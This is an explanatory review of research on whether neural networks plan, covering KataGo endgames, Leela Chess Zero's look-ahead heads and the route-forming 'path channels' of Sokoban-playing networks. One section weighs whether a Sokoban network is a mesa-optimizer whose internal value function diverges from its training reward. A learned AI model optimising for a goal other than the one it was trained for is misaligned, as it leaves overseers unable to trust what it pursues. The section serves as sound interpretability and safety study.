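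Other chess networks have produced sequences that look more purposeful. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) presents a long king walk, once played by the grandmaster Nigel Short, as an example of long-term planning by its network. As in Berliner's endgame, a good evaluation of each step could produce the same walk. Another example in the paper is more informative because it includes a comparison. The network pushes a pawn to b4, trapping a white rook on b3, but doesn't make this move if White has no pawn on b2. Its choice therefore depends on whether the trap works, but a network that had learned to recognize trapped rooks well would also take the b2 pawn into account, without looking ahead.

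### KataGo against a perfect solver

A program can beat every opponent and still misjudge positions, because strength is a relative measure. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which uses AlphaZero's design, against exact answers. The test positions were endgames in which the players had secured most of the board and were contesting small, separate areas. A solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results to find the perfect move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

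The hardest positions were 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, all winnable by half a point. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58.2 percent of them without search and in 73.6 percent with 100 visits. For a much weaker network, the same search raised success only from 40 to 43.6 percent. In easier positions, taken from later stages of perfectly played endgames, the strong network chose a winning move 94.3 percent of the time without search and 98.3 percent with it. When KataGo played such endgames out against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it held on to the win in 90.8 percent of them.

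Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network's results improved fairly steadily on most of the positions, while the strong network's improved at first and then got worse. In one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but with a longer search the move's value fell and the program switched to a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves had stayed high throughout, so they did not separate those moves from the winning ones. In another problem, a losing move with a low prior gradually received almost all the visits.

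Leela makes similar mistakes. According to Husna and Müller, an earlier study compared it with endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. In some positions the network alone chose the right move, but a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

KataGo plans under Bush and colleagues' definition, as any tree search does. Yet it missed wins and sometimes did worse with more time. Researchers who saw only its moves and expected planners to improve steadily with computation might have wrongly concluded that the strong version does not plan. The slight drop in the DRC's success after 16 thinking steps is therefore weak evidence against planning in that network.

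### Do a program's evaluations agree with each other?

Most positions have no exact solution to compare with. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided the need for one by looking for pairs of evaluations that cannot both be right. They ran four checks on Leela, normally with 400 visits per position:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. Black's capture of the knight in the g6 puzzle is such a move.
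- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the program itself considers best should leave the evaluation about the same.
- **Mirrored positions.** Exchanging the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, should make no difference to the player to move.
- **Rotated boards.** In positions without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board should make no difference.

Leela scores positions from −1 to +1. Its scores differed by more than 0.25 in 0.01 percent of mirrored positions, 0.05 percent of forced moves, 0.2 percent of recommended moves and 0.6 percent of rotated boards. The figure for rotated boards is based on the largest difference among several versions of each board. Those boards were randomly generated, so Leela had probably had little practice with similar ones. An automated search for bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures among these boards.

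The check on recommended moves bears most directly on planning. If a program's score for a position already takes account of where its chosen move leads, playing that move should not change the score much. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent. After the move, the estimate dropped to zero because White could now force mate. Leela had searched and chosen a line, but its search had not found the forced mate.

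Such surprises became much rarer with more search. With a single visit, which uses the network alone, 11.2 percent of recommended moves produced a gap above 0.25. The share fell to 0.5 percent with 100 visits and 0.03 percent with 3,200. Tests of Stockfish also gave some evidence that more search makes play more consistent. A version with an older, handwritten evaluation was more consistent overall than the version with a neural network, but it needed 4.1 million positions per search to match Leela's strength, while the neural version needed 81,000. When Fluri and colleagues limited the handwritten version to 81,000 as well, it was no longer more consistent.

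Consistency does not measure planning. A program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four checks without considering any future moves, while Leela and Stockfish both plan but fail some of the checks.

### A rule of thumb that improves with time

Thinking steps could help a network that follows rules as well as one that plans. The gain from them remains the most striking of the behavioural results because it seems natural that only a planner would use the extra time, but a Sokoban network could use it to mark "dead" squares, from which a box can never reach a target. It would start with the corners. On each pass through its layers, it would mark further squares from which every possible push leads to a dead one, and it would avoid pushing boxes onto marked squares. More passes would mean more marked squares and fewer fatal pushes, at least until the marking was complete. The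 rule would work on new layouts and with extra boxes, and a network could learn it from fairly few levels. Training might even reward the player for walking in circles while the network marks more squares.

A network that only marked dead squares could show all three of the properties that Guez and colleagues looked for without representing a sequence of moves. A network that drew up routes for its boxes and revised the bad ones could show them too. Nobody has proposed that the DRC works only by marking dead squares, and that rule alone would not solve 99 percent of levels. But a large enough collection of similar rules might come close, and Bush and colleagues say more generally that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour in these puzzles.

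They therefore compared the behaviour with the network's activations. They saved a copy of their own DRC after every million steps of early training, then measured how much each copy benefited from five thinking steps and how well probes could decode its future moves from its activations. The two measures rose together, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes could decode those moves well.

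## Plans found inside Sokoban-playing networks

To plan in Sokoban, a network has to represent where boxes will go, as well as the dead squares they must avoid. Bush and colleagues looked in their DRC's activations for information about where boxes will go, and then tried to change it.

Sokoban's rules are local, since a push affects only the player's square and the two squares beyond it. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to store any plan square by square. The DRC has room for this, because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, the researchers looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event doesn't happen again in the level. The labels depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers let it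 finish each level before labelling the squares.

### Reading routes from the activations

The simplest probe used the 32 numbers for one square to choose among the five answers. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 played levels and tested it on 1,000 others. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. They therefore calculated a separate F1 score for each answer. For "up", this score combines the share of "up" predictions that were correct with the share of true "up" squares that the probe found. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the range of scores across the four directions, using the second layer for boxes and the third for the player.

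| What the probe read | Box pushes | Player's arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Activations for a 3×3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The scores for the raw board are low because a simple probe that sees nine squares can't trace a route across a level. In the first row, the probe gains little from seeing the neighbouring squares as well, because the network has already worked out the route and stored each part of it at the corresponding square.

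The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from specific boxes to specific targets. The outputs often contain mistakes, more in the player's path than in the boxes' routes. The network almost always corrects them in later steps.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a timed list of actions. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes were only modestly better than probes that read the raw board, so the network does not seem to store such a list. Its plan is more like a map with arrows showing where each box will go, without specifying which box the player will move first.

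### Routes that change before the first move

The arrows become more accurate as the network gets more time to think. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the F1 scores for both facts rose over those ticks. This suggests that the network uses the extra time to refine its plan. Among copies saved early in training, those whose arrows improved during the thinking steps were also the ones that solved more levels because of those steps. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since many abilities improve together early in training.

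A set of hand-made levels tested the connection more directly. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second target on the entrance square with another box next to it. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the player has to push that box out of the way instead. The network solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps. To solve half of the levels with longer corridors, it needed one thinking step for six squares, two for ten and three for 14.

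A simple dead-square rule would not help in these levels, because the entrance is a target and a box can safely stay there. In the examples that Bush and colleagues decoded, the player's planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the planned first push changed.

In other decoded examples, the network dropped a route because the player could not get behind the box to push it, or redirected one of two boxes it had assigned to the same target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that saves work by searching from the start and the goal at once.

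This part of their evidence, pictures of selected levels, is weaker than the probe scores. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how readily AI agents could reach the same conclusions. They gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but withheld the results and internet access. On average, the agents' reports contained 75.8 percent of the original study's 11 main findings. The agents did best on the probing results and did not find the search from both ends. The test is not independent, because Chung also worked on the original study. The language models might also have seen that study in training, although other agent systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings.

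### Writing in a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they affect play. They designed 200 levels, including rotations and reflections, in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which one box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chooses the short option.

A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its five answers. Adding the list for "left" to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to answer "left" there. If the network uses the same information, its behaviour should change too. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route until the player had followed it. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison,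 they made the same edits with the weights of untrained, random probes.

| Layer edited | Player's path: trained | Player's path: random | Box route: trained | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box routes are better evidence than the player's path, although the 98.8 percent for the player's path is the most striking figure. The success rates of random edits to the player's path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the third layer, so at least one of the five random probes must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. These levels have only two routes, so an edit that spoils the short one may be enough to send the player down the long one. Leaving out the "never" part of the edit also hurt the player-path results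 much more than the box results. For boxes, random edits to the third layer hardly ever worked, while the trained ones usually did.

The researchers also used edits to improve the network's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the network solved none without thinking steps and most with enough of them. Adding an arrow that led the player into the corridor, or one that sent the nearer box out of the way, let it solve some of these levels without thinking steps. The edit supplied part of the plan that the network would otherwise have needed those steps to work out. Edits that only disrupted the network's activations would not be expected to improve its play.

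### Path channels

These experiments show that the routes exist and matter, but not how the network produces them. It could still recognise a whole route as a familiar pattern and refine it over several ticks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looks for the procedure in the weights of the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained for their earlier thinking-time experiments.

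Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand. Twenty track the future movement of boxes, each in one direction. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or two. Ten channels do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the next action, eight mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

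Reading a plan from this network therefore requires no probe. The path channels also show roughly when a move will happen, which the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded did not. Short-term channels cover about the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps ten to 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

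### How a path grows and how it dies

Taufeeque and colleagues call the DRC's small filters kernels. Each is a 3×3 grid of weights.

One set of kernels uses the image of the level to place the first short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend these pieces. If the "box right" channel has a high value on some square, a forward kernel raises the value one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises the value one square to the left, because a box pushed right from there would land on the original square. Kernels for turns connect channels for different directions, so a path that goes down can continue to the right from the square below. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

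Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a transition model, which represents how each action changes the board. The clean pattern comes from averaging many kernels. Some individual kernels match it well, but most are shifted, cover an extra square or differ from it in other ways.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, went straight up, turned at a wall, and then ran into a second wall. The negative value from the second wall travelled back towards the junction and weakened the path there. This allowed the other branch to grow and meet the path coming from the box.

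When the researchers made the negative values at the last wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, in cases where part of a path had faded sharply after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 percent in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the network also using negative values in short-term channels for other purposes, such as avoiding pushes that make a level unsolvable and choosing between competing paths.

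### Two equally good paths

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level to show how the network chooses between paths. A box in this level can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Parts of both paths are already visible at the second tick of the first step, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar values on the box's square.

Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the pieces that start at the box and at the target, and the turning kernels extend them around corners. Negative values from the target and the obstacles stop the pieces from growing too far. Meanwhile, "down" and "right" compete on the box's square. Each short-term channel reinforces itself and subtracts from the channels for other directions, so a small lead grows quickly. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right", and it dominates by the end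 of the second step. The extension kernels then strengthen the path that goes down first, and the other path fades.

When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. This confirms that the network chooses between the paths through competition between these channels. But the choice can involve very little evaluation, since a slight bias in the weights determined it in this case.

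Another experiment tested whether the network favors short paths or paths it completes quickly. A box had two routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven. The researchers wrote both into the network's memory at the start, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with a higher value because its final stretch was straight. When the gap in the long route was three squares instead of two, the network chose the short one. The network usually finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete, and it seems to have no separate measure of length.

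### Testing the account

If the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, erasing their memory should do much more damage than erasing other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what channels had stored in earlier steps while letting the network recompute what it could from a single observation. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the number of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the number solved by 41.3 percent. Even with all the path channels' memory erased, the network solved about 42 percent as many levels as before, presumably because it can redraw a short route within one step.

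They also edited the channels to make the player take a different action, and compared this with edits based on probes. Their scores count single actions, while Bush and colleagues produced complete detours, so the two sets of results don't measure the same thing.

| What the researchers edited | Next action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
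| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |
| Final next-action channels | 99.7% |

The channels are clearly better than the probe for the player, but they may be no better for boxes, where the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues think that probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect the action. The 99.7 percent figure shows only that the last stage before the output controls the output, which would also be true of a network without a plan.

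The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found the same structures. Using an automatic method, they identified 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight player channels in each, along with similar extension kernels. Most of the networks also had the pattern of competing directions. The main network had developed this pattern by about 19 million of its two billion training steps. The DRC that Bush and colleagues trained separately also began to benefit from thinking time early, within its first 50 million steps.

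Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on levels far larger than the 10×10 boards, including outer walls, used in training. On a 40×40 version of the level with the junction, the network's paths faded after 10 to 15 squares, and it failed. They then multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by a constant, which kept the paths strong over longer distances, and the network solved the level. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop. For boards of this size, they also had to replace the network's final layers, which only accept the original board size, with a small probe that chooses the action.

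The account correctly explained why the network failed, and a repair based on it worked. The researchers also tried scaling all the weights, or only the path channels' kernels, but neither worked as well. They understood the network well enough to know roughly what to change, but they found the best repair by trying several.

### Does the network plan?

By the definition that Bush and colleagues use, a program must form plans, evaluate them and act under their influence.

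There is strong evidence that these networks form plans. Two groups found planned routes in separately trained networks, one by using probes and the other by examining individual channels. The weights show how the routes grow piece by piece, so the network is unlikely to be just recognising whole routes as learned patterns. The plans are incomplete, though. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, then another, then the first again, and this account of the network does not explain how or when it switches.

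The evidence that the plans influence the network's actions is just as strong, especially the results from editing box routes and from the corridor levels that the network solved only after an edit.

Evaluation is the weakest of the three. The network predicts some consequences. Its kernels encode where a push will move a box, its negative values mark impossible pushes, and in the decoded examples it also represents that a target holding one box has no room for another. It drops routes that fail these checks. But it does not appear to score whole routes and compare them, and in the level with two prepared routes it took the worse one.

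Bush and colleagues found the same limitation when they changed levels while the network was playing. When they added a wall that blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished. The network's weights may explain why. A new wall sends negative values back along the route, but a new opening sends none, and the existing route keeps suppressing competing routes.

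The DRC does plan under this definition, which does not require a program to find the best plan or compare many of them. It plans without a hand-written search or an explicit model of the game. It also uses rules of thumb. Some of its channels seem to help it avoid unsolvable positions, and small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, can change its route.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

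Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training optimises a network's weights to earn more reward, but if the resulting network does its own optimisation, its goal might differ from the one that training rewarded. AI safety researchers have long worried about this, but for years they had no clear example to study.

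FAR AI, which also did the work on path channels, first made the claim in a 2024 blog post, *Pacing Outside the Box*. The evidence at that point was behavioural, in that the network did better with extra time and walked in circles to get it. One reader asked whether the network might be using the time to process the picture more elaborately, as a deeper network would, instead of searching. The reader noted that Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities.

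The weights only partly settle whether the network uses extra time to search or to process the picture more deeply, because the two are less distinct than they sound. With extra time, the network extends paths, removes blocked ones and chooses between those that remain, which is a kind of search. But it does this by applying the same small filters repeatedly, as a deeper network would do with a picture.

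Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network has learned a value function, a measure of how good its options are, that differs from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels do not reflect a route's length. The experiment with the 13-square route supports this claim. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, where the route that connects first is usually the shortest.

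Whether this counts as optimising depends on the definition. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search or optimisation as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The DRC considers a few partial routes for each box and keeps whichever becomes strongest. The slides conclude more cautiously that the network has "sort of a value function".

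An earlier FAR AI post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a small network that solves mazes by filling in dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says it is of little use for studying more capable systems because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network handles more complex problems, with several boxes, impossible pushes and conflicts over targets, but its goal is nearly as fixed. Its kernels start paths at boxes and targets and join them, and the researchers do not identify a separate representation of the goal that someone could replace with another.

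Bush and colleagues found that the network forms routes even in levels with no player, where nothing can move. They take this as evidence that it searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. It is equally good evidence that the network does so automatically, whether or not the level can be solved.

So the network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer under a generous definition, and it is a valuable example because researchers can trace much of what it does. It provides far less evidence about the systems that originally raised the concern, whose goals would be broad enough to differ in harmful ways from what they were trained to pursue.

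### A puzzle that suits the network

Sokoban and the DRC are unusually well suited to each other. The network's memory has a location for every square, and a push moves a box by one square, so a 3×3 kernel can represent the whole effect of an action. The boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a search that works from both ends.

Bush and colleagues tested other networks to see how much depends on this fit. They found similar evidence in two DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, whose planned routes became more accurate from layer to layer. This kind of planning therefore does not require a recurrent network. But all these networks had activations laid out like the board.

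Changing the game affected the results more. In a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, Bush and colleagues used probes and found little sign of the player's full future path. Probes for only the next 16 steps worked better. The decoded paths changed more than in Sokoban and often led to a nearby target, such as a pill that lets the player eat the ghosts. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they did not report any edits to test whether the paths affect play.

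Chess is even less like Sokoban. A bishop can cross the board in one move, so a kernel that covers only neighbouring squares could not represent that move in a single step. In Sokoban, a route stays open unless the player blocks it, but a chess network that plans would have to include an opponent's replies, which it does not control, and give up a line if the opponent has one good answer to it. According to the 2024 blog post, Leela probably plans too, but its method is likely much more complicated, and there was no clear sign that it builds up a plan step by step.

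## Signs of look-ahead inside a chess network

Like the Sokoban networks, Leela Chess Zero keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store a future move at the squares involved in that move, so they looked there.

### How the network handles a position

The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, like the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A transformer for language divides text into short chunks called tokens, and Leela treats each of the 64 squares as one token. Each square has a set of 768 numbers at each layer. The network computes the first set from what stands on the square and from a list of the other squares that some chess piece could reach from it in one move.

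Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For every board position, each head computes a 64 × 64 table whose 4,096 entries set how much information one square receives from another. The network's 360 heads produce about 1.5 million entries per position.

After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers for the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. In the g6 puzzle, it scores the knight sacrifice using the numbers for the knight's square and g6. If the coming mate influences the choice, information about it has to reach one of those two squares from h4 by the end of the last layer.

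The standard version of the network also receives the last eight positions of the game. An altered position has no matching history, so Jenner and colleagues gave the network some extra training to play without the history. This did not weaken its play.

### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, taken from human games, in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. A network could solve many of these from superficial features, so they used a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter out the easy ones. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 percent, because their tests check for one known line, and a network that misplays a puzzle could be representing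 any of many wrong ones. To make sure the line was predictable, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40.

Cruz, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, both built on the team's code. They give the paper's thresholds as 5 percent for the player's first move and 70 percent for the reply.

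The filter made a large difference. Jenner and colleagues recall in their blog post that results on ordinary tactical puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. They chose the exact thresholds by looking at sample puzzles and did not tune them to the results. Even so, the findings describe only positions where a strong network outperforms a weak one, which are a small part of chess.

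The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered positions for activation patching. An alteration had to mislead Leela but lower the weak network's log odds for the right move by no more than 0.2. The researchers threw out alterations that clearly improved the player's position, such as leaving the enemy queen where the player could take it, because these just give Leela a better move to play. From the rest, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. With a piece on h6 in the g6 puzzle, Leela no longer chooses the sacrifice, while the weak network, which already gave the sacrifice little probability,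 responds to the two positions in nearly the same way.

### Patching the rook's destination

Jenner and colleagues patched each square at each layer separately. In the g6 puzzle, the square that matters most in the early layers is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers it is g6, where the network reads off the score for the knight move. Both results follow from how the network is built. In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two half-moves after the sacrifice.

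The same order appears on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third half-move lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88. Excluding that square, the altered square and the target of the first half-move, the largest effect in each puzzle averages only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against the largest effect among about 61 others.

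If the network gives the right move a probability of 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 1. A fall of 1.88 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.153, which lowers the probability to 0.153 / 1.153, or 13 percent. A fall of 0.55 lowers it to 37 percent. If the network starts at 90 percent, the larger fall lowers the probability to 58 percent, and the network still plays the right move. The average effect can therefore change the network's choice in some puzzles but not in others.

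The researchers also measured the value network's estimated chance of winning and got similar results. Information stored at h4 therefore affects both the network's evaluation of the position and its choice of move. This is slightly stronger evidence of planning, but it does not show that the network evaluates the final position of the line.

### One attention entry

The information at h4 has to reach g6 to influence the knight move. The researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its attention pattern carries information from the target of the third half-move to the target of the first. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

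They then set only that entry to zero. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. One number among 1.5 million is unlikely to matter this much unless it is part of a route that the network relies on. The timing fits too, because patching h4 has its greatest effect just before layer 12, and patching g6 has the larger effect just after it.

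In most puzzles, though, removing the entry did less damage. The network may have other routes from h4 to g6, or it may choose some of these moves without looking ahead. L12H12 also seems to specialise in sacrifices. But when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than removing the one.

### Heads that follow the pieces

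If the network represents a rook arriving on h4, it also has to compute what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads' tables by hand and found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, spread fairly evenly through the layers. In a knight head, for example, g6 exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's jump away, such as f8 and e5. They found weaker signs of heads for other pieces and suspect that the network handles queens mostly by combining bishop and rook heads.

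Any chess network could use such heads to track which pieces attack each other now. To test whether they also help with future moves, the researchers cut the information leaving the target square of the third half-move, but only in heads for the type of piece that makes this move. If a rook is going to h4, for instance, the rook heads can no longer carry information from h4 to any square except the rook's source square. The researchers kept that connection so that the network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences. They used only puzzles with a line longer than three half-moves, because mate on the third half-move leaves no further consequences to work out. This excludes the g6 puzzle.

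This cut lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. It removes up to about 1,800 entries, so it should do more damage than removing one. The controls are more informative, because making the same cut in the heads for the other two types of piece had little effect, as did cutting the information from a random square. The damage comes specifically from losing information about where a rook on h4 could go next, or what it would attack. The heads apparently compute this for pieces that have not yet arrived, in addition to their simpler uses.

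### Reading the third half-move

The third line of evidence is a probe, which the researchers modelled on L12H12. It starts from the target square of the first half-move, which Leela's own output supplies, and gives every square *y* on the board the score

(U · h_y) · (V · h_1)

where h_y is the list of 768 numbers for square *y*, h_1 is the list for the first half-move's target, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third half-move. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square.

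The researchers trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it found the right target square 92 percent of the time. The baseline probe, trained on the copy of the network with random weights, reached 15 percent.

A trained network holds many facts about attacks and defences, and a probe might infer the move from those. The 92 percent figure is therefore most convincing alongside the patching results, which show that the network uses what it stores at that square. The researchers selected puzzles with predictable lines, so the figure applies only to those.

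Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, to compare them with puzzles that it solves internally but then plays wrongly. They used the original network with its game history and found similar patterns. Their probe reached 90 percent accuracy.

### Which moves share a square

Jenner and colleagues had noticed that their results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a new square. Cruz based a labelling system on this. The first target square in a line gets the number 1, and each new target square gets the next number. In the g6 puzzle, the knight and then the pawn land on g6, and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112.

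| Label | What happens | Effect of patching the third half-move's target | Heads with the clearest effect when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three half-moves land on different squares | Weaker | None stands out |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures on that square | Weakest | None stands out |
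| 111 | Both sides capture on one square | Impossible to separate from the first half-move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

The average of 1.88 therefore combines large effects in some puzzles with modest effects in others. L12H12 also matters more in 112 puzzles that end in mate than in those that don't. Another head, L12H17, shows the opposite pattern in longer lines. This looks more like a set of specialised parts, each handling certain kinds of tactics, than one general procedure for looking ahead.

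### The fifth and seventh half-moves

Many of the puzzles last five half-moves, and Cruz collected another 2,200 that last seven. Too few hard puzzles were that long, so Cruz relaxed the filter to include those where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20 percent.

Patching the target of the fifth half-move had some effect in most groups of puzzles, but the size varied widely. The effect was strongest in 11223 puzzles, in which the player sacrifices a piece, sacrifices again on another square, and then makes the decisive move. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles and almost absent in 11233 puzzles, in which the fifth half-move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. Cruz found the same ranking for the third half-move.

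L12H12 also follows the pattern. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the target of the fifth half-move to the targets of both the third and the first. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. If so, the network reuses one mechanism for different distances into the future. A network that had memorised each combination separately would not need such a mechanism. But Cruz formed this rule from the same puzzles it describes, and it has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the rule predicts that the head mainly carries information from the fifth half-move, but the head carries it from the third.

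The signs of look-ahead become faint at the seventh half-move. Patching that move's target square has a small effect in most groups, and a probe identifies the square only slightly more often than it does in a random network. Cruz suggests that this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. However, this is a limit on what these methods can detect, and they could miss information spread thinly over many squares.

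### The opponent's replies

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the opponent's half-moves. A probe can decode them from the activations, although it decodes the opponent's second reply less accurately than the player's next move after it. But patching a reply's target square had no substantial effect in any of Cruz's groups unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. In the g6 puzzle, and in the other 83 percent of cases like it, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching cannot separate the two.

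Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The filter kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may need little computation to find it. The test may also be unable to detect the information, because it only measures drops in the log odds of the player's correct move, and hiding the opponent's best reply should not lower them.

Either explanation could be correct, and neither shows that the network takes the opponent's replies into account. Jenner and colleagues mention in their blog post a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they never tested it systematically. A network that represented only its own side's moves could still solve many forced combinations, because the opponent has no real choice in them.

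### Two good lines

All these tests follow a single line of play. To find out whether the network represents several lines at once, Cruz searched more than four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30 percent, and every half-move that followed at least 70 percent. Each line had to last three half-moves, the correct line could not end in mate, and the player's four target squares had to be different. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

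When Cruz patched the target square of the third half-move in either line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. Cruz used only altered positions that made both first moves worse, so the shift did not come from an alteration that favoured one of them.

The network thus holds information about two possible continuations at the same time, each supporting its own first move, but this does not necessarily mean that it compares them. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one leading move tends to raise that of the other. A network that scored each line separately and combined them only at the final step would produce the same shift. L12H12 fits this description, because it carried information from the third half-move to the first within each line and hardly at all between the lines.

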